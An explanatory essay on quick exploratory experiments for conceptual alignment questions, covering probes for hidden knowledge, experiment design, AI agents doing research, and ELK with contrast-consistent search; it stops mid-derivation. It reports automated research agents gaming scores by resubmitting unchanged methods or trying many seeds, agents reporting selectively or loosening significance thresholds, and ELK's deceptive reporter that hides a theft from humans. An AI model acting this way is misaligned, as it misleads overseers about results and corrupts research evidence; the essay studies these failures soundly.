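# Quick exploratory experiments as probes for conceptual questions in AI alignment

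## What is a conceptual question in AI alignment, and how could a quick experiment bear on it?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. Much of this work is engineering, but some of it is held up by conceptual questions, where nobody is sure what the words in the question should mean. Examples include whether a language model believes what it writes and whether it has goals. When argument about such questions stalls, some researchers run a small, quick experiment to test the intuitions behind the argument.

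A question about a bus shows how the stalling happens. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google language model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers, and "Volvo", which also counted as correct, had a probability of about 1 percent. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

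Suppose two researchers disagree about this result. One says the model knows who makes the bus, because the information is inside it and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. The other says the model doesn't know a fact that almost never reaches its output. They can agree on every number and still disagree, because each uses "know" in a sense that makes their own conclusion true. The practical problem behind this disagreement, getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer, is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

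A conceptual question is one that is hard partly because it is unclear what its terms should mean. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a broader definition in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where conceptual research is any research that empirical feedback loops or formal methods cannot easily evaluate. This includes some long-range forecasts whose wording is clear. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith also points out that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which is roughly what one would expect where feedback is weak.

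A quick exploratory experiment takes hours or days and tests where an intuition holds or fails, before the researcher has a settled hypothesis to confirm. Such experiments don't fit neatly into the usual division of the field into conceptual and applied research. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, put experiments on the applied side. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early center of alignment theory, asked where that left software experiments on foundational ideas. The answer was that the experiment is applied and the rest is conceptual. In exploratory work, though, a researcher may switch between the two several times in an afternoon.

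### What a researcher can do to a model in a few days

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. The network uses the stream's final state to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine the probabilities. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights are set during training and then stay fixed.

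Prompting needs no access to any of this: the researcher asks the same thing in many wordings and compares the answers. With a model whose weights are public, one can also save the activations and fit a linear probe. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labeled examples and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. *LUMOS* (2026) follows a standard recipe. Pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, take the activations at the last token, fit a separate probe at each layer, and keep the layer that does best on a development set. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1.

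A good AUC shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activations, for instance by pushing them along *w*, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights, by training the model further on new examples. A toy network is a small network trained on artificial data whose true structure the experimenter knows and can check an interpretation against.

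The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates for late 2026. They are for experiments on a model with at most ten billion parameters, using one rented GPU at a few dollars an hour, and exclude the researcher's wages.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Whether behavior stays consistent across wordings and situations | Minutes to hours; under $1 to about $100 |
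| Reading activations | Where in the network two kinds of input start to differ | Under an hour; a few dollars |
| Linear probe | Whether a weighted sum of activations recovers a property | Minutes on a laptop, given the activations; almost nothing |
| Causal intervention | Whether the network uses what a probe finds | Hours to two days, much of it debugging; $5 to $50 |
| Fine-tuning | How easily a behavior appears or disappears, and what changes along with it | Hours to a day; $10 to a few hundred |
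| Toy network | Whether a proposed mechanism can arise at all | Minutes to a day; nothing to about $20 |

More ambitious experiments quickly require much more computation. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, for each of three models, and had another language model grade them. They list the amount of computation as a key limitation because it restricted them to one wording per question and to models of seven to nine billion weights. A pilot on fifty questions would have been a quick experiment, but the full study was not.

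### Four ways a result can bear on a concept

No measurement decides what "know" ought to mean. It can still move the argument, most simply by refuting an empirical premise in it. Sceptics about belief in language models often argue from incoherence: a model may give an event a 60 percent chance and then turn down a bet that anyone who believed this would take. Whether models really are that incoherent is a factual matter, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it by prompting alone. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and put 16 differently framed questions about each case. For each case they then inferred a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j* their model is

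logit Pr(action *j*) = α_j + β_j · logit(z),

where logit(x) is log(x/(1−x)). Apart from the two constants that belong to the question, only *z* may influence the decision. If a model's answers had no common thread, a *z* inferred from some of them would be useless for predicting the others. For the most capable models it ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time; weaker models did much worse. So the premise fails for the strongest models, at least in these settings. A sceptic can still maintain that belief takes more than predictable behavior, but that is a different argument and the sceptic now has to make it.

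An experiment can also show that something people have hypothesized exists. To test for hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues first had to define it. They measured a model's knowledge of a question as the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External methods may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal ones may use its activations. Knowledge is hidden if some internal method beats every external one by a clear margin. The bus question has eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranks three pairs correctly, asking the model whether each answer is true ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. Across three models and four types of fact, the probe always beat the external methods, by 40 percent on average.

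One successful probe is enough for an existence claim, as they note, so they did not need to search for the best one. The claim about "every external method" is weaker, because the main comparison covers only three and somebody might find a better way of reading the outputs.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 1,200 candidate conclusions from logical premises, half of them valid. The model answered YES every time when asked whether a conclusion followed. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. This suggests the model had knowledge that its answers didn't show, but much of that information was also available without a probe. The difference between the YES and NO logits alone reached an AUC of 0.89. The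 model still always answered YES because this difference was positive on all 1,200 trials, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off. Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

"The model knows but does not say" therefore covers at least two conditions. A verdict can be miscalibrated, meaning the logits rank the cases well but the cut-off is in the wrong place, or concealed, meaning only the activations carry it. Both differ from absence, where the activations don't carry the verdict either. For example, when the same model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, the probe scored only 0.58 and the logits 0.54. Changing one number, the cut-off, fixes miscalibration. Detecting a concealed verdict requires access to the internals, and nothing helps when the verdict is absent. In the logic task most of the gap was miscalibration,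 and the concealed part shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with eight billion weights.

A misplaced cut-off cannot account for the gap in the "Volvo Buses" example, because Gekhman's measure depends only on how answers rank. Villuri and colleagues raise a separate concern about experiments in which the model writes its own answers. In their version, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. It is unclear whether this also holds for answers as short as "Volvo Buses".

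Some experiments produce results that neither side predicted. When the label for a valid conclusion was the letter B and the label for an invalid one was A, the AUC of the logits in a four-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 under one ordering of the options. People should have expected about 0.5 if they thought the model could not tell valid from invalid, or something near 1 if they thought it could. A score of 0.03 means that the model ranked almost every pair backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly. Villuri and colleagues call this a failure to bind the verdict to an arbitrary symbol. That description seems right, but it hardly explains why the ranking should reverse. Gekhman and colleagues were also surprised to find that on 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced that answer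 once in 1,000 samples. They expected a model to make occasional mistakes on things it knows, but offered no mechanism for why it would never give the answer in so many attempts.

### Experiments that help to form concepts

*Entering New Fields* (Steinle, 1997) describes a kind of experimentation typical of periods when no theory, or even conceptual framework, is available. Richard Burian gave a similar account in *Exploratory Experimentation and the Role of Histochemical Techniques* (1997). For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science had seen experiments only as a way to answer questions posed by theory. Karl Popper's version of this view is the best known. On this view, a test without a settled hypothesis is merely premature.

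Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four features of Steinle's account. The experimenter varies many conditions systematically, looks for if-then regularities, revises existing concepts or forms new ones where the regularities require it, and tries to reduce the set-up to the conditions necessary for the effect.

Charles Dufay's work on electricity in Paris in the 1730s shows most of this. At the time, electricity was thought of as a single thing, the power of a rubbed body to attract small objects. Some people had also reported repulsion, which others attributed to attraction from nearby bodies. Dufay established that repulsion was real, then varied materials, sizes, distances and ways of electrifying a body to find out when it occurred. He found a partial rule, that a body attracted to an electrified object and electrified by contact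 with it is then repelled. He saw no clear pattern in the other results. Then, with a piece of gold leaf floating above a rubbed glass tube, he brought up a third electrified body. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a resin, attracted it. Dufay wrote that this disconcerted him prodigiously. After many more trials he proposed that there are two electricities, one typical of glass and one of resin, and that each repels its own kind and attracts the other.

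He had changed the vocabulary for stating a theory of what electricity is, without testing such a theory. Within six years a leading textbook presented the two electricities as a fact of experience. Benjamin Franklin later explained them as a surplus and a shortage of a single fluid. His explanation was controversial, but the division into two kinds remained.

Burian's case is the embryologist Jean Brachet, who disturbed the normal workings of cells to find, in Burian's words as quoted by Elliott, "correlations between the presence of nucleic acids at particular times and places" and the changes that followed. The concepts were also unsettled in this case. Brachet recalls in *Rewriting the Book on Nucleic Acids* that textbooks in 1927 recognized two kinds of nucleic acid, "animal" and "vegetal". Biologists now call them DNA and RNA and find both in animals and plants.

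### Where the comparison with neural networks is weak

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a fair case for treating networks as Dufay treated glass and copal. Developers grow networks through training instead of designing them, so they typically do not know how a network performs its task. Researchers therefore have to observe, conjecture and refute, as natural scientists do.

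A regularity found in one afternoon with one language model, however, may be true of little beyond that model. Rubbed glass behaves the same in Paris and in Leiden, but language models differ from one another, and their makers keep replacing them. In *Inside-Out*, the gap between internal and external knowledge averaged 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama, a model of similar size from Meta. The misplaced cut-off that explained so much in Qwen3-0.6B was absent from the four-billion-weight version.

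It is also harder to say which outside conditions an experiment on a language model represents. Haueis (2022), in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience*, argues that a concept formed in an experiment has to hold up when compared with conditions outside it. The physiologists who found "bug detector" fibers in the frog's optic nerve in 1959 made this comparison by moving a fly-sized object across a photograph of a frog's habitat. The fibers fired when the object moved but not when the photograph itself did. A language model has no natural habitat. Outside the laboratory, it receives whatever users and other programs feed it, and many alignment questions concern systems that nobody has built yet.

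The largest difference may be the vocabulary. Dufay could define his two electricities by what his experiments showed because the terms had no earlier use, whereas "know", "believe" and "want" already have established meanings. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein place on attributing belief to a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe that ranks answers well gives evidence of accuracy but little evidence about whether the network uses the information.

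Borrowed words can still be useful. *Experimental philosophy of science* gives the example of researchers who model disinformation as a virus. They don't think it is literally one, but the models from virology help. "Belief" may likewise help predict what a chatbot will output. But a developer who has to rely on a model's report of a danger that no human can check needs the model to "know" about the danger in something close to the ordinary sense. Substituting a measure that is well-behaved but means less invites the charge of streetlighting, which is working on what is easy to study instead of what matters.

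## How is an intuition turned into an experiment that takes a few days?

Designing a quick experiment on a conceptual question takes roughly seven steps:

1. Write down the intuition and the argument that rests on it.
2. Find a premise of the argument that could be false.
3. Ask each side what it expects to see.
4. Choose an operationalization, something measurable to stand for the vague concept.
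5. Choose the smallest system in which the question still makes sense.
6. Add a control, a comparison run that shows what to expect if the hypothesis is false.
7. Fix a time limit.

A researcher who starts at step 4, with whatever is easy to compute, may choose a measure unrelated to any premise that the two sides dispute.

### From a story to a premise that could be false

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, covers the early steps in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022). He wants every project to have an intuitive story of what it is looking for, and his example is a project on modularity and broad peaks. A network is modular if its parts do a lot internally but pass little information to one another. Training moves the network's weights towards a peak in performance, and the peak is broad if many changes to the weights leave performance the same.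 In Wentworth's story, the inside of a module can change in many ways without affecting performance, as long as the module passes on the same few numbers, so modular networks should sit on broad peaks.

Wentworth admits that nobody could look for this in a trained network yet, because the story doesn't define a module or a change within one. He thinks that is fine at this stage because the story gives the search a direction, even if it turns out to be wrong. Without such a story, he expects researchers to catalogue patterns and forget why they wanted them.

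One reader pointed out in the comments that even if the whole network is a single module, its insides can be changed in many ways without changing its outward behavior. The story therefore needs a further premise, that dividing a network into modules creates more freedom than leaving it whole. Another commenter suspected that dividing it creates less freedom, since a divided network has to behave correctly in two places.

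A rough count makes the objection concrete. Suppose a network has *n* weights, preserving its behavior imposes *k* conditions on them, and each condition removes one degree of freedom. An undivided network then has *n* − *k* degrees of freedom. If the network consists of two modules, and what passes between them must also stay the same, that adds *m* conditions and leaves *n* − *k* − *m*. If what passes between them can vary, the modular network has *n* − *k*, the same as the undivided one. The count is crude, because real conditions overlap, but it takes five minutes and shows that the argument as stated does not support its conclusion.

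The same commenter preferred a different argument for the conclusion: modularity seems to go with abstraction, abstraction with generality, and generality with broad peaks, since a general solution needs little fine-tuning. The count does not refute this argument. A defender should predict that among networks that perform a task equally well, the more modular ones tolerate larger changes to their weights, while a doubter should predict no relation or the reverse.

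### Choosing the measure

Wentworth believes that most of the value and difficulty lie in operationalizing the concepts. In his work on abstraction, the intuitive idea was that an abstraction keeps only the information that is relevant far away. He then spent most of his effort finding a formulation that fitted all his examples and made the intuitive claims provable.

The first decision in an experiment on modules is where to look for them. Some interpretability methods examine the graph of computations in a network, others examine directions in activation space, and others break the weight matrices into simpler components. Each method assumes something different about what the network's parts are, and Wentworth calls such an assumption an ontology. An algorithm that looks for clusters in the graph will probably miss a concept stored as a direction in activation space, so finding no clusters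 may not mean that the network lacks modules.

Wentworth therefore advises researchers to derive the ontology instead of assuming it. One suggestion, which he credits to a colleague, is to change one human-interpretable thing in the training environment and see what changes in the trained network. In a toy network, this takes one more short training run. He intends this advice for people who adopt the first measure they think of, and the advice to operationalize for people who stay abstract forever.

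Adam Shimi replied that there is not always a right operationalization. A researcher can become attached to a neat one and overlook the parts of the phenomenon it leaves out. Wentworth answered that when no operationalization is right, the concepts were usually confused to begin with. That may be true, but it does little to reduce the risk here, because conceptual questions normally start from confused concepts. For example, someone too attached to Gekhman and colleagues' ranking measure of knowledge could forget to ask whether the network uses what the probe finds.

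An easy precaution is to measure the same property in two ways that could disagree. For the breadth of a peak, one could add random noise to the weights and record how fast performance falls, and separately compute the curvature at the peak. If the predicted relation appears under only one measure, researchers have so far learned more about the measures than about modularity.

### System, control and clock

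The smallest suitable system depends on the concept. For modularity, a toy network with two unrelated tasks and separate inputs for each is enough, because the experimenter knows that a clean division is possible. Studying belief requires at least a language model that can answer questions. Results from a very small model can be misleading, as they were with Qwen3-0.6B and its misplaced cut-off, so it is worth spending a few dollars to repeat the experiment on the next larger model.

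A control has to rule out the most plausible boring explanation. Experiments with probes often use a network with shuffled weights as the control. The modularity experiment should compare networks of the same size, trained on the same task to the same error, that happen to differ in modularity. Comparing across tasks would not work, because an easy task might produce both cleaner modules and broader peaks.

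The time limit matters because after a disappointing result there is always one more variant to try. Two days is a reasonable limit for an experiment on a toy network. It helps to write down beforehand which results would justify a third day.

### When a false belief does little harm

In 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised more than twenty papers, described research stages that explain how strict each of these steps needs to be. After picking a problem, a researcher moves through exploration, understanding and distillation. The aim of exploration is to gain information. Understanding begins when the researcher has a specific hypothesis to test, and distillation turns the results into a few claims with enough evidence to persuade a sceptical reader. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they feel they ought to have a hypothesis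 and an obvious next step while they are still exploring.

His test for the exploratory stage is whether the researcher is learning fast enough. If they have learned nothing in the last few hours, it is time to try something else. This test favors fast, crude experiments over slow, conclusive ones, and even looking closely at a single prompt is a legitimate experiment.

False beliefs are tolerable for a while during exploration, because an explorer who keeps trying to break each new belief and keeps getting varied information will soon run into results that a false belief cannot explain. Too much caution at this stage can also do harm, since researchers find good tests of an unproven idea by working out what it would imply. In the understanding stage, the researcher is testing the belief itself, and designs further experiments and interprets their results on the assumption that they bear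 on it. Nanda therefore asks for more rigor at this stage, with strong baselines, cases drawn at random instead of picked, and a habit of asking whether an observation was more likely under the favored hypothesis or under a rival. He makes an exception for existence claims.

Researchers can easily move from one stage to the next without noticing. A plot made on Tuesday becomes the reason for Wednesday's experiment, and by Friday they are treating the plot as a finding, although nobody has tested it.

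### What a cheap test is worth

Information per unit of time can be given a number. The following example is invented. A researcher thinks an idea has a 50 percent chance of being true and can choose between two tests. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*),

which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected gain from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, weighting each result by how likely it is.

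| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if the idea is true | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of a positive result if the idea is false | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hours needed | 4 | 16 |
| Probability of the idea after a positive result | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Probability of the idea after a negative result | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Expected gain in bits | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Expected gain per hour | 0.023 | 0.018 |

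Test A has an overall chance of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75 of coming out positive, and a positive result raises the probability that the idea is true from 0.5 to 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. The increase is small because test A often comes out positive for false ideas. Test A is still slightly better per hour than test B, so it makes sense to run test A first.

Four runs of test A take 16 hours, as long as one run of test B, and would do as well if the runs were independent. Their expected gain would be 0.31 bits, and four positive results would raise the probability to 0.84. But the runs can share a flaw that makes test A come out positive when the idea is false. Suppose the test checks whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, and the true statements on the list happen to be shorter. A model that responds only to length will pass every time, because a new random seed doesn't change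 the list. In the extreme case, where every repeat must give the same result as the first, four positives leave the probability at 0.60, and a researcher who treats the runs as independent will wrongly put it at 0.84.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the same error on the scale of a research program. Ten papers may each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, they can all be wrong for the same reason, and someone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about shared assumptions that nobody has identified.

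### Many looks at the same data

Exploration creates another statistical problem, because each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests where there is nothing to find therefore has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one false positive. Fitting a probe at each of 20 layers carries a similar risk, although the exact figure will differ because neighboring layers resemble one another.

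One remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold for each test. With a threshold of 0.25 percent, the chance of any false positive in 20 tests falls to just under 5 percent, but real effects become easier to miss. For quick exploratory work, it is usually better to run as many tests as one likes, treat any positive result as a hypothesis, and test that hypothesis on fresh data. The fresh data must not have been used in the search, including to choose the layer, prompt or random seed.

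### What has changed now that AI agents run the experiments

In 2026, small experiments became very cheap to implement. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small experiments, each with a numerical threshold that the result had to pass. Before anything ran, the models forecast the outcomes and ranked their proposals. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments. The median implementation took 12 minutes, and a set of five experiments proposed by a single agent cost about $15, including the cost of proposing them. Other models judged 194 of the 415 to be sound, valuable and new. The study had no human baseline and was not about conceptual alignment, but the agents were clearly able to implement small experiments.

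This changes which of the two invented tests to run first. Test A was the better choice only because it took a quarter of the time. If an agent can run either test in an hour, test B yields about three times as much information per hour, so there is little reason to start with test A.

Agents can also run long searches. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a fully supervised strong model, with 1 meaning the whole gap. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They did better without a prescribed workflow, partly because they ran small tests of an idea's premise before full training.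 This is similar to step 2. However, when the team tried one of the best ideas on a production model, the improvement was within the noise.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running such an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven alignment failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones.

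That last point is another case of the problem of many looks, and agents look at results far more often than people do. Chen and colleagues made each agent write up its method and freeze the text before training, so that it could not fit the rationale to the result afterwards. They still caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. In two thirds of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents went further by trying many random seeds, keeping the best model and using it to train the next generation.

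Results on how agents analyze data are mixed. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to report selectively in one setting but reported selectively in up to 100 percent of their analyses in another. It proposes a statistical method to detect and correct for this selection. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving an agent a prior belief shifted its conclusions towards that belief, even when no particular result was requested. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to pick, among defensible analyses, the one closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but one agent's verdict flipped. In one run, that agent loosened the significance threshold to count a result with *p* = 0.10. A researcher who delegates an analysis should therefore read the estimates before the agent's summary, and should probably not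 mention which answer would be welcome.

### The steps that remain slow

Choosing the experiment is harder to automate than running it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model to choose experiments for alignment research. They collected about 360 project proposals from two training programs for alignment researchers and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on each. The planned work had to fit into about a week, and they instructed the model to maximize bits of information gained divided by time to completion, which is Nanda's test almost word for word.

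A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert and graded the plans from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher. Training directly on these grades raised the score by 18 points. In Ye and Benton's main result, a cheaper grader, updated with the expert's written feedback, achieved the full gain with a tenth as many expert judgments. But nobody ran the plans, so the 18 points measure agreement with Claude Opus 4.5 about what a good experiment looks like. Such grades call for caution because, in earlier work that Kanke cites, experts rated models' research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

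Kanke's own study did run all the experiments, and the models' judgment looks worse in its results. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Picking the experiment the model wrote down first did about as well as using its ranking. The models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them highly.

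Defining success in advance was also harder than it looks. A fixed threshold keeps researchers from making excuses afterwards, but someone still has to examine the result. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, and a fifth of the sound experiments that passed produced inconclusive evidence. Four proposals tested nearly the same claim about prediction errors, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

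Turning a concept into something measurable also remains slow. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent to build benchmarks, which meant deciding what to measure and how. Working alone, the agent built one on which it scored 90 out of 100, too easy to be informative. When a person gave it a one-sentence direction, to test whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, it scored 84 on the resulting benchmark. With detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources, it scored 44, and the score of a model not involved in the process also fell by about half. A lower score shows only that a benchmark is harder, but a model also checked the selected versions and judged them valid. The effect was much smaller on a second topic.

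Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, which seems to contradict this. But their agents already had human-built benchmarks to optimize, whereas human direction helped where no measure existed yet. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures with public benchmarks, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of the harder problems they left out. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

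Controls are also difficult to delegate, because an agent may make mistakes that no person would think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell it is being tested.

Agents have also been poor at deciding what a failed experiment means. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. One agent had budgeted 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. These were mid-2026 models, and newer ones may do better.

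In one of the two projects, the agent looked inside a network for signs of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It tried a few signals, none worked, and it concluded that the network's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a huge leap. An idea still has a 25 percent chance of being true after a negative result on the stronger of the two invented tests, and the agent's tests were weaker.

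## Can experiments find what a language model takes to be true?

ELK began as a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows it safe on its pedestal. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without working out, somewhere in its activations, that the camera would stop showing the room.

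One remedy is to add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the easy cases, and ideally a reporter trained on those labels will also answer honestly in cases that nobody can judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot distinguish if the labels are correct. The direct translator reports the predictor's own information about the diamond in human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answers when people are right, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They differ only where a person would be fooled, which is where an honest reporter is needed. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favors the simulator because it reproduces them.

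Christiano and colleagues then played a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it would fail. One proposal was to penalize complicated reporters, on the theory that translating is simpler than simulating a person. It fails if the predictor's model of the world is so large that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person. Another proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers are inconsistent across cases, but a dishonest reporter could also give consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues doubted that consistency checks alone could establish the truth by excluding every false story, although they called their argument far from watertight.

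Their organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also offered a prize for ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The translator's answers should vary more because it distinguishes a real diamond from a fake, while the simulator answers yes to both. But a reporter could also earn this reward by randomizing its answers.

Under these rules, one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method. The list of rejected methods grew, but it was unclear which failures would happen in a real network. Christiano and colleagues also had no formal definition of "know". They relied on cases where nobody would dispute that the predictor knows, and listed signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the computation that tracks the diamond and helps the predictor predict the footage accurately.

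### A search that uses no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, removed the step that creates the human simulator, which is training on human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on a property of truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. It works as follows:

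1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token.
3. Normalize the activations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
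4. Fit a linear probe *p* that gives each text a probability of being true. Choose its weights to minimize the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions.
5. Answer each question with the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), reading anything above 0.5 as yes.

The two terms in step 4 are

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. A few values show how they work together:

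| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one gives the answer yes and the other no. Burns and colleagues knew that the loss does not determine whether a high probe output means "yes" or "no". When evaluating CCS, they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so CCS could never score below 50 percent.

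Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after the researchers moved the cut-off so that both answers came up equally often. Correcting the misplaced cut-off therefore accounts for about half of CCS's advantage over the plain answers. A misplaced cut-off also explained most of the gap in Qwen3-0.6B. A linear probe trained on the correct labels was right 83.7 percent of the time.

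The result closest to ELK came from a test with misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to see whether the model would continue the pattern. Most of the models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

Burns and colleagues called their work a proof of concept that an outside source of truth may be unnecessary. That would matter a great deal for ELK, because a method that uses no human answers doesn't reward imitating them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, describes work that builds directly on that of Burns and colleagues.

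However, the accuracy figures could not show that CCS had found the direct translator, because people can answer all of the test questions, and on such questions the translator and the simulator give the same answers. The case for CCS as an approach to ELK also depended on the premise that few features of a language model other than truth satisfy the consistency conditions.

### Two lines against the premise

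Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let *h* be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question. Choose the probe so that p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

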